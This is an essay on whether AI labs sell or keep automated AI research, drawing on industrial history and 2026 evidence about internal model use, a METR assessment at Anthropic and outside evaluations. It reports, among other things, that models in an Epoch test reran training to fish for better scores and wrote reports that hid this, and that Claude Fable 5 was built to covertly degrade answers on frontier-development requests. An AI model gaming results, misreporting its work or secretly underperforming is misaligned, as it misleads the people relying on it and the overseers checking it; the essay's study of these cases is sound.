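A lab might not have to choose between selling automated research and keeping it. It can keep its newest model and go on selling the previous one, losing only the revenue from customers who would have paid for the improvement or who leave for a better product. How many leave depends on the lab's lead. If last year's model still beats everything else on the market, the lab loses very little revenue by keeping the new one, but in a close race customers will go to whoever releases first.

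Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a lab with a long lead should sell its models at a high markup, while one with a narrow lead might do better to keep its best model and build products with it that competitors can't match. This makes some sense for ordinary software, where a lab may soon be competing with its own customers anyway. It works less well for research help, because a lab far ahead has the most to lose by helping others catch up. The article also concedes that a lab keeping its best model to itself would probably destroy its income from selling model access. It quotes Sam Altman rejecting the idea: "I want to put that in everyone's hands." The commitment is clear, but Altman made it while selling widely was still very profitable.

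User data gives labs a weaker reason to release than revenue does. Customers find failures that nobody inside the lab would think to look for, which helps the lab improve its product. Their feedback is less useful for making the model better at AI research, because the lab's own staff and agents already use it for that all day and can report exactly what went wrong.

So far, labs have moved towards internal use without giving up sales. Anthropic's own share of Claude usage rose to a third, but its quarterly revenue still grew by 47% because it had far more computing power to divide. Dylan Patel expects customers' share to keep shrinking, and he too thinks that a lab in a very fast takeoff would keep its best model about six months ahead of the public one. A lab would stop selling altogether only if a megawatt of research now were worth more than several megawatts a year later. That could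 happen if progress became so fast that a year's delay meant losing the race, or if labs could not rent more computers at any reasonable price.

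## Were earlier research tools kept in-house or sold?

Chemical makers, telephone companies, chip makers and investment firms have all built research tools or methods better than anyone else's and had to decide whether to sell them. Some kept them for decades, and others changed course when the market or the law changed. These cases are useful for showing which circumstances mattered, but they can't be used to estimate the odds that an AI lab will sell, because the well-documented ones aren't a random sample. Sales are probably over-represented, since a company that licenses a tool leaves contracts and customers, while one that quietly keeps a tool may leave no record.

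### Chemical secrets and chemical plants

The chemical industry went from extreme secrecy to routine licensing in about half a century. In the late 1800s three German companies, Bayer, BASF and Hoechst, led the world in synthetic dyes. They sold the dyes but kept the methods secret. Arora (1996), in *Patents, Licensing, and Market Structure in the Chemical Industry*, describes how German dye makers combined patents with secrecy. They patented individual compounds without revealing which ones went into a particular dye, or patented a whole family of compounds when only a few were useful, so that a rival had to test them all. Dyes whose composition rivals couldn't identify often sold for 40–50% more than standard colours.

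This worked until the First World War, when a British blockade cut the United States off from German dyes and DuPont decided to make its own. By 1919 DuPont had spent $11 million and gained access to the German patents that the US government had seized. It still had to lure chemists away from German companies, in violation of trade secrecy laws, by offering ten to fifteen times their salaries. Dye making relied on trial and error, and Arora argues that such knowledge is hard to patent because a valid patent would have to be narrow and would reveal a great deal to competitors. Companies therefore patented what they could state clearly and kept the rest secret.

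After the Second World War, specialised engineering firms became important in the chemical industry. They designed and built plants for other companies, and most sold no chemicals themselves. Arora and Gambardella, in *Implications for Energy Innovation from the Chemical Industry*, report that these firms engineered nearly three-quarters of major new plants between 1960 and 1966 and granted about 30% of process licences. The figures for the 1980s were similar. The number of US companies making polyethylene rose from 2 in 1947 to 14 in 1961, and the number making ammonia rose from 12 to 42. Demand was also growing quickly, and Arora doesn't claim to know how much of this increase came from licensing.

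Since the days of the dye makers, chemical engineering had developed general ways to describe a process, which made patents clearer and know-how easier to hand over. There were also many more buyers, especially small companies and companies in developing countries. Arora and Gambardella stress that gaining more customers helps specialist suppliers much more than having the same customers grow bigger.

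Buyers could also choose between competing processes. Around 1910 a Standard Oil scientist, William Burton, developed the first commercially successful way of "cracking" heavy oil into lighter products, but the company was reluctant to invest in it. After an antitrust case broke up Standard Oil in 1911, one of its successors commercialised the process and licensed it at a high royalty. The price led other companies to develop alternatives, and one of them, UOP, became a leading supplier of refining technology.

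Because engineering firms sold processes to anyone who would pay, chemical producers gained less by refusing to license their own, and many began to license too, though some did so far more than others. Of the new plants that Union Carbide built for itself or licensed to others in the 1980s, 44% were licensed. At Dow, which sold much the same products, the share was 5%. Arora also cites an estimate that licensors captured only about a third of the profit from an innovation, which makes Dow's caution easier to understand. In the earlier invented example, licensing raised a producer's income from 44 to 50 only because the producer collected the newcomer's whole profit. If it collected a third, its income would be about 33, and it would do better to refuse.

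The engineering firms mostly improved and spread processes that others had invented. With a few exceptions, the radically new ones came from large oil and chemical companies. A healthy market in research tools can therefore exist while much of the most original work stays inside a few big firms.

### Chip-design software

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out circuits and check them before manufacture. In the early 1960s nobody sold it, so large companies wrote their own. According to EEJournal's *A Brief and Personal History of EDA, Part 1*, a Bell Labs program called BLADES cut the time to design and debug a circuit board from six months to one. IBM, RCA and Texas Instruments also had large in-house teams.

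Wally Rhines, then an executive at Texas Instruments, recalled on SemiWiki that the company saw its design software as a competitive advantage and the first outside vendors as a threat. By 1978 its engineers were rebelling because they wanted the commercial system that competitors had adopted. Texas Instruments bought from a vendor, Mentor, in the early 1980s, but later went back to its own software. When Rhines returned from another division in 1987, the company's share of the semiconductor market had fallen from nearly 40% in the early days to between 10% and 15%, which was too small to justify custom tools. Texas Instruments committed $25 million to an outside supplier. Rhines later ran Mentor and may favour the vendors' side, but falling market share is a plausible reason for buying tools from outside. A company with a tenth of the market can spread the cost of its tools over only a tenth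 of the chips, while a vendor can spread it over most of the industry.

IBM relied on in-house tools for much longer. In *EDA in IBM*, Darringer, Davidson and colleagues (2000) credit these tools with giving the company "a significant competitive advantage" over four decades. But by then open standards had completely replaced IBM's own circuit-description languages, and another company, Quickturn, was marketing some of IBM's simulation machines. An Intel manager quoted in Design & Reuse's *OEMs to EDA world* said that Intel designed its processors mostly with internal tools and its communications chips mostly with commercial ones.

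The work that stayed in-house was generally the most advanced. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan describes chip makers gradually shifting their own tool development to state-of-the-art technology as vendors took over the rest. Sometimes work also moved back in-house. Goering (2005), in *EDA development going in-house, analyst says*, reported that 27% of engineers used in-house tools in 2004, up from 9% in 1997. Gary Smith, the analyst who gave the figures, blamed vendors for selling tools suited to previous generations of chips. He said companies preferred to buy tools but built their own when nobody sold what they needed.

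Selling design software is now a large business, with revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to SEMI's *ESD Alliance Reports Electronic System Design Industry Posts $5.7 Billion in Revenue* (2026). But Rhines, in another SemiWiki article, put the vendors' revenue at a steady 2% or so of what chip makers earn. That is good business for a company that doesn't make chips, but it would be much less attractive to a lab that could use the same tool to make the valuable product itself.

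### Bell Labs and the antitrust lawyers

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947. Five years later the company offered a licence to anyone who would pay $25,000 as an advance on royalties. It also taught buyers how to make transistors. In April 1952 more than 100 people from almost 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium, and over 30 companies bought licences. Sony, then small and struggling, took one in 1953, and by 1957 it had released a pocket radio that went on to sell more than 1.5 million units.

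Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, give two reasons why AT&T licensed the transistor so generously. The US government had sued in 1949 to break up the company, and managers did not want to draw attention to its market power by charging high prices. Some Bell engineers also hoped to learn from what other companies did with the transistor. AT&T could afford this more easily than most inventors because it made its money from telephone service, while the licensees were making radios and hearing aids.

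Nagler and colleagues measured the effect by comparing 72 of Bell's transistor patents with patents of the same age and field that had been cited equally often before 1952. After the licensing began, citations from other companies' patents rose by about 135% relative to the comparison group. A fair comparison is hard to find for an invention as important as the transistor, so they also compared citations to the same patents from different industries, with similar results. Cutting the royalty to zero in 1956 produced no further jump, which suggests that access mattered more than price. The increase was especially strong among companies that had attended the symposia, but most of the extra patents came from inventors who had not attended.

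The 1956 change was part of a consent decree, a settlement that ended the antitrust case. AT&T had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that patents building on Bell's work increased by 17% over the next five years. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6% among large, old companies. Bell's own follow-on patenting fell, but by less than the increase among others.

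None of the increase was in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. The published version of the study (2020) reaches the same conclusion. AT&T's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from AT&T's own factories, so a competitor could use Bell's patents freely but have nobody to sell to. Forced access to a lab's automated AI researcher might likewise do little for competitors if the lab still controlled something else they needed, such as computing power.

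Forced sharing can also change where companies do their best work. During the Second World War, the US government organised a synthetic rubber programme whose members had to share what they learned. Output rose from less than 10,000 tons in 1941 to nearly 850,000 in 1945. But Arora and Gambardella report that some members kept separate research groups outside the programme to avoid sharing their results, and that many of the major advances came from outside it. The Bell decree gave Bell less reason to do this because it made only existing patents free, and Bell could still charge reasonable royalties on later ones. A rule that made AI labs share their future research would be closer to the rubber programme.

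### Google's chips and the Medallion fund

Google began using its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), in its data centres in 2015 and started renting them to cloud customers in 2018. Customers still couldn't buy one in February, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In April, Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet, announced that the company would deliver TPUs to "a select group of customers" for their own data centres, according to Futuriom's *Google and Blackstone to Create TPU Cloud Service* (2026). Deliveries began in the second quarter, but Alphabet expects most of the revenue in 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* (2026). By October, sales of complete TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to the growth of Google's cloud business, Haranas (2026) reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode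 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*.

The most surprising customer is Anthropic, whose models compete directly with Google's. Anthropic's deal for TPU computing expands to 3.5 gigawatts in 2027 and makes it the main customer for two generations of the chip, according to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026). Computing power is one of the things a rival lab most needs, but refusing to sell it would probably not have held Anthropic back much, because Nvidia sells AI chips too. The income also pays for more research, and Digital Today reports that Pichai thinks outside sales would help fund the next generation of chips. Customers can also train models on TPUs without learning how to design the chips.

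Renaissance Technologies, an investment firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons in 1982, made the opposite choice. Its researchers look for patterns in market prices, and its Medallion fund trades on what they find. Medallion returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing years, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. Medallion no longer takes new outside money. When BloombergQuint published *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box*, outsiders could invest in three other Renaissance funds, which managed about $26 billion but performed less well.

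According to the columnist Noah Smith, Renaissance keeps its Medallion fund closed because the fund's strategies stop working when too much money follows them. Each large trade moves the price and uses up part of the opportunity. At 66% a year, $1,000 would grow to about $6.7 billion in 31 years, so Medallion has to keep paying out its profits to stay small. Any new investor would take returns from the existing ones. Secrecy alone is a weaker explanation, because Renaissance, though famously secretive, could let outsiders invest without telling them how the fund works, as it does with its other three funds.

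### What decided the outcome

Five conditions seem to explain much of the difference between these cases: how many buyers there were, whether they competed with the owner, whether the owner could sell use of the tool without revealing how it worked, whether the law intervened, and how easily others could copy the tool or do without it.

| Tool or method | Buyers | Do they compete with the owner? | Can the owner sell its use and hide the method? | Legal pressure to share | Copies or substitutes | Outcome |
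|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German dye methods, before 1914 | Few | Yes | No | No | Slow to appear | Secret |
| Chemical processes, after 1945 | Many | Rarely, for engineering firms | Only in part | Yes, in the US | Common | Widely licensed |
| Chip-design software | Many | No, for vendors | Yes | Little | Common, except for the newest chips | Mostly bought, with advanced tools in-house |
| Transistor | Many | Rarely | No, Bell taught it | Yes | Quick, with Bell's help | Licensed after about four years |
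| Google's TPUs | Few but very large | Some do | Yes | No | Nvidia's chips | Rented, then sold |
| Medallion's strategies | Many | Yes, for the same trades | Yes | No | Rare | Closed |
| Automated AI research | Many, but few for frontier training | Some do | Mostly | Little so far | Often months behind | Mixed |

Most of the conditions favour selling automated AI research. Almost any organisation that does research is a potential customer, and a drug company threatens a lab no more than a hearing-aid maker threatened AT&T. Paid access also solves much of the dye makers' problem. Labs, like dye makers, learned much of what they know through trial and error, and their knowledge of training would be hard to patent and risky to license. A research service lets a lab sell the work without revealing its methods, apart from whatever rivals recover through distillation.

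Help with frontier training looks different, because the few likely buyers are mostly competitors. The chip industry suggests a split in which vendors handle ordinary work and the hardest work stays in-house. Anthropic fits this pattern fairly well, since it sells a general model but blocks some frontier development work. However, Google sells to Anthropic, which shows that even direct competitors can make a deal if the buyer has another supplier.

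### Where the comparison breaks down

The earlier tools did little to improve themselves. Chip-design software comes closest, since better chips make the software run faster, but people still had to invent the next version and factories took years to build. An automated AI researcher can start working on its own replacement right away. This weakens one of the main reasons other tools moved out of in-house teams, which was that engineering firms and software vendors gained more experience from their many clients than any single customer could. A lab with thousands of research agents can generate a lot of experience by itself, as long as it has the computers to run their experiments.

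Renaissance couldn't keep reinvesting in its Medallion fund because each extra dollar earned less than the one before. An AI lab will also run into diminishing returns, but a better model might raise the value of all the computing power the lab already has. If that effect were strong enough, the lab would have even more reason than Renaissance to put everything into its own work.

Owners also have much finer control over an AI service than they had over a patent. In 1933 DuPont licensed its cellophane technology to a competitor, Sylvania, for a royalty of 2% on sales up to an agreed share of the market and 30% on anything above it, which made growing beyond that share unprofitable. DuPont could only limit how much Sylvania sold, whereas a lab can read each request, decide whether to answer it, and change its rules overnight. Selling may therefore become more common but matter less, because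 a lab could have a million customers and still refuse all of them the kind of help that would let them catch up.

How long a lab waits to sell may matter even more. AT&T took a little over four years to go from inventing the transistor to licensing it widely, and Google took about three to start renting out TPUs and eleven to start selling them. Others could still catch up after those delays, partly because the technology took years to develop and partly because Google's competitors could buy Nvidia's chips. But if a lab's automated researchers double in speed every year and it sells each version three years late, its own researchers will be eight times as fast as the ones its customers can use. With a delay of three months, they will be only about 19% faster. The lab would be selling automated research in either case, but its customers would have much chance of keeping up only with the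 shorter delay.

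## Who uses automated AI research today, and who can buy it?

The labs that build the best models also use automated AI research the most. Outsiders can buy much of the same ability, but they usually get it a few months later and can't use it for everything. Most of the evidence comes from the second half of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on their own use of AI and an outside group spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic.

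### Agents at work in OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running. Before June, the organisation's people worked more hours than its agents ran. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures running time, not output. A researcher who starts four agents and discards three of the results adds as much to the total as one who uses all four.

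The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 each. Over 250 working days, that comes to at least $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. OpenAI's own costs are lower. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was roughly 4.5 times its estimated spending on inference, and if OpenAI's margin is similar, $600 of tokens costs OpenAI about $130. A university group that wanted to work the same way would have to pay the full $600 per person per day.

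OpenAI also sorted its agents' work using Epoch AI's categories for AI research. In January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of everything, notably technical help and monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of their output. Attendance has fallen this year at the office hours that several teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

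The agents succeeded more often as the year went on, but people had to keep correcting them. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used another AI agent to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out the uncertain cases, so the success rates are fairly uncertain. The company nevertheless says it has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

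None of these figures measures how much faster OpenAI's research is going. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than the usage figures suggest, because the tasks agents can't do will take up more and more of researchers' time.

Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August is closer to what outsiders want to know, although it depends on ratings by Claude models. It can't be compared directly with OpenAI's ratio, because an agent that ran all night on an experiment designed by a person would add to OpenAI's count but wouldn't be leading the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish the share of research done by AI, how well people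 oversee the agents, and how the lab divides its computing power.

The writer Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's trend line and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The steep rise since February supports this projection. But most of the gains so far have probably come from the easier kinds of work, so the trend is weak evidence of when a model will be good at choosing research goals.

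### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the speed of progress at Anthropic. Its staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. It did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

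METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR drew on several kinds of evidence for this judgement and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

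When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic may also really have sped up more than its rivals. Comparing labs is difficult because no public record includes the other labs' newest internal models, and at Anthropic such models made a visible difference. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

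METR guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%, but called this guess substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if progress is now twice as fast, AI assistance added 0.8 and everything else 0.2, so without AI the lab would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

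The finding is more credible because METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Earlier evidence was easier to dismiss. When Anthropic surveyed its staff about how much more productive they were with Mythos, the answers suggested a fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it.

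Readers still have to take a lot on trust. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The two had agreed that Anthropic could remove non-public information and that METR could disclose when it had done so. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. That reason is plausible, and it also shows how the company divides what it sells from what it keeps, since it will rent Claude to almost anyone but won't describe in detail how its own researchers get the most out of it.

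The redactions also make it harder to check Anthropic's public statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that it had exceeded that figure. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public statement was not false. But METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

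A factor of two matters because Anthropic had promised to treat a dramatic acceleration of its research as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Outsiders without access to Anthropic's private data could not have raised this doubt with much confidence.

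### Public models without a lab around them

Outsiders who give a public model a research problem and leave it alone get much weaker results. Epoch AI tested this with InnovationEval, a test in which a model must invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first round. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each on AI chips and told them to find a new way to improve a language model after its main training. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

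On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and the figure was only 15% when Epoch compared the two methods after similar training time. Sol also seems to have produced its method by copying older ones. Fable 5's technique didn't help at all.

Both models also wrote misleading reports. When they failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance alone would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. A customer who bought this work would need a competent researcher to check it, which removes much of the saving.

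Newer models did better, but not because they had better ideas. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, which it had probably seen in training. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several bad results. No model matched the paper's performance, even when it already had the idea, so carrying out the research was also difficult.

This test covered only one paper, and it was a hard test because people publish the ideas that worked. A human team with the same 3,000 chip-hours and no knowledge of SDPO might well have found nothing either. But MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a second experiment with a similar outcome. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days, thousands of dollars of computing and the central questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial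 progress on the questions. The papers' original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. Among other faults, the agents misjudged what was worth publishing and were bad at backtracking when an approach failed.

Models look much stronger when someone else chooses the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a separate agent wrote the code. It compared them with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' scores with 2.3 times less compute, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human run. The confidence interval for the 2.3 figure is wide (1.15 to 4.37) but entirely above 1.

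The models tested so far are good at choosing the next experiment and running it, but poor at finding worthwhile ideas and reporting when those ideas fail. A lab has hundreds of experienced people to supply the ideas and catch the failures, so it can get a large speed-up from a model that would do badly alone. The same should be true of any customer with good researchers. A company that hopes to do AI research by buying the service without hiring researchers will probably be disappointed, at least with these models.

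People outside the leading labs who have the right skills are already doing automated AI research on a small scale. Prime Intellect, a start-up that sells computing and training tools, ran 153 autonomous attempts with 18 frontier models at a contest to train a small language model faster. Each run used eight advanced chips, and some lasted eight days. OpenAI had reported a similar test of GPT-5.6 Sol that used one chip for less than a day. Prime Intellect isn't convinced that methods found this way would work for training a large model.

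Another group asked models to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 found new improvements to a solution from Hiverge, a start-up whose product is automated algorithm discovery. Anyone who bought access to Fable 5 could have used it this way. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on Hiverge's version. They started from an older one instead and got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule.

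### How far behind the public is

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Jacob Brinton estimates the gap between internal and public models at Anthropic, using a METR chart of their AECI scores. The chart dates each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it. For each day from late February to late September 2026, Brinton subtracted the best public model's score from the best internal model's. The average difference was about 5 points. It rises to 5.4 if the calculation allows for the weeks when Fable 5 was off the market under a government order, and another variant gives 4.5.

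The gap in months is the gap in points divided by the number of points Anthropic gains in a year, multiplied by 12. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives Anthropic's own estimates of that yearly gain, which are 15.5 points up to Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, and 28.8 points after it.

- At the earlier speed, 5 / 15.5 × 12 = about 3.9 months.
- At the later speed, 5 / 28.8 × 12 = about 2.1 months.

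The second figure is a better guide to how long customers have to wait. The first shows how many months of progress that wait represents at the pace before late 2025. Using Brinton's lower and higher estimates changes the figures only slightly, to between 3.5 and 4.2 months at the earlier pace and between 1.9 and 2.3 months at the later one. Anthropic also estimated a pace of 67.4 points a year by measuring from Opus 4.6, which would shrink the gap to less than a month, but that estimate depends heavily on one large jump, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

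An average gap of two months is much closer to the three-month delay in the earlier example than to the three-year one. With a gap that size, a customer's automated researchers would be slower than the lab's, but not hopelessly so. However, the estimate covers only one company over seven months, and the gap is sometimes larger than the average, because it narrows each time Anthropic releases a model and then grows until the next release.

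One of the widest gaps between staff and public access came with Claude Mythos Preview. Most Anthropic employees had an early version by late February. On April 7 the company announced the model but gave access only to selected partners, because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software that Anthropic thought a general release too dangerous. The model scored about 161, judging by the company's graph, compared with about 153 for Opus 4.6 two months earlier. At the previous rate of progress, that 8-point gain would have taken around six months. The public got its first model of this class on June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with new safeguards, about two months after the partners got access and three and a half months after most of the staff did.

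Anthropic's stated reason for holding back Mythos Preview was unrelated to gaining a research lead, but its employees could use the model for their own research in the meantime, so the delay probably helped the company anyway. A delay can also help a lab that didn't choose it. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 Sol came on June 26, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. For a few days, the public couldn't buy either company's best model.

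The labs also run their models on a scale that few customers can afford. Parekh compares a 36-hour research run inside a lab, which used 31 million tokens, with a $200-a-month subscription, which would run out at about 3 million tokens in the same time. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the difference in total computing at something like 10,000 times. His figure sounds like a guess, but both comparisons can be right, since a lab can do many such runs at once.

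Money can partly close this second gap. Parekh's 31 million tokens would cost about $1,250 at the highest list prices, which most university departments could afford for an important experiment. Mythos Preview, by contrast, was not for sale at any price in March. Mink, in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, thinks early access and large budgets could reinforce each other. A lab with both can try more ideas on a better model and use what it learns to build the next one.

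### What is on sale

Coding agents are the most widely used research service. OpenAI sells Codex and Anthropic sells Claude Code, by subscription or according to use. Customers can use them to write training code, run experiments and analyse the results, much as the labs' own staff do. OpenAI also uses its researchers in its advertising. Its *The work now within reach*, which explains why customers find more worth paying for as models improve, repeats the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays.

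Discovery agents do something narrower. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. The user supplies a working program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the program, the system tests each version, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. The rounds continue for as long as the user is willing to pay for computing. AlphaEvolve works well for problems such as scheduling or chip layout, where a computer can measure which answer is better, but not for deciding what is worth studying.

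Google used AlphaEvolve internally before offering it to customers. When it announced the system, the company said that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found had been running in its data centres for over a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power. Faster code found by AlphaEvolve had also cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google Cloud began offering the system to selected customers in December 2025, at least a year and a half after Google first used it. That delay is far longer than the time between Anthropic's internal use of its models and their public release.

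Start-ups are a third group. Edison Scientific launched an agent called Kosmos in late 2025 and charged $200 a run. The customer uploads a dataset and a question, and Kosmos reads papers, analyses the data and writes a report, mostly in biology and related sciences. Weco sells an agent that rewrites machine-learning code to raise whatever score the customer chooses. Many of these companies rent their underlying models from a frontier lab. The lab's next general model may do the start-up's job without any special design, as Fable 5 did with Hiverge's solution.

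| Service | Examples | What the customer has to supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | Codex, Claude Code | Research ideas, direction and checking | Long tasks often need human correction |
| Discovery agents | AlphaEvolve | A working program and an automatic score | Useless where nobody can define a score |
| Research start-ups | Kosmos, Weco | A question and data, or code and a score | Many depend on a frontier lab's model |
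| Computing and training tools | Prime Intellect | Most of the expertise | Customers have to do more themselves |

Frontier labs' contracts forbid one of the most valuable uses of these services. Anthropic and OpenAI don't allow customers to use their models' output to develop competing models, and Google has a similar rule for Gemini. The wording is vague about what counts as competing. A company that trains a general chatbot clearly competes with the labs, while a hospital that trains a small model to read X-rays clearly doesn't. A start-up that builds a coding assistant for banks could fall on either side, and may not find out which until a lab objects.

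A contract also does little to stop a customer who is determined to break it. The seller has to notice the breach, prove it and be willing to sue a customer, perhaps in another country. Breaches can be hard to notice because a rival can ask for help with one small part of a training system at a time, and each request may look like ordinary programming. A lab might therefore prefer to build the restriction into the product, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

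### The limits on Claude Fable 5

When Fable 5 went on sale on June 9, a paragraph in its 319-page system card disclosed that Anthropic was limiting the model's help with some kinds of AI research. If the system detected a request related to frontier model development, it would make the answer worse without telling the user, through what the card called "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness". For dangerous requests about biology or cybersecurity, Fable openly switched the user to a weaker model.

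Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It argued that its terms already banned competitive use, and that enforcing the ban through the model "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". The protests began within hours, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

A limit on 0.03% of requests could still affect a large share of frontier model development. Very few people do this work, so even blocking it completely would affect only a tiny part of the traffic. If one request in a thousand concerned frontier development, a limit on 0.03% of all requests would cover 30% of those requests. Outsiders would need to know how many such requests there were to judge how much research the policy affected.

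Many critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best research tools in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopoly. The secrecy was also a practical problem, because a researcher who gets a deliberately poor answer instead of a refusal may conclude that a good idea doesn't work rather than look for help elsewhere. The damage could then spread into papers and products without anyone knowing its source.

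Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, made a different objection, which would apply even if the model refused openly. He objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier research while obstructing others who tried to do the same. He expected the frontier to keep advancing and the imbalance of power to grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about the effect on medicine. He imagined a model that refused to help with cancer research and became "a bit dumb" about the AI side of work on Alzheimer's disease. His example is probably unfair to the policy as Anthropic described it, since the policy was aimed at the development of large language models. But a classifier can make mistakes, and it might have wrongly flagged a medical team training its own model.

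Howard is right that a limit on customers alone does nothing to slow the company that imposes it. The limit can still make the world safer if the customers it stops would have been more reckless, as Anthropic believes. Patel wants labs to release their best models much sooner, but thinks it might be sensible for those models to refuse to do frontier machine-learning research, so that foreign adversaries can't use them to speed up their own research.

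Anthropic reversed the secrecy by the following day and apologised. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation for hiding the limits. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so making it robust takes time. An invisible safeguard can be targeted more narrowly and produces few false alarms. The company chose the invisible one because it was faster to build and it wanted to release the model quickly.

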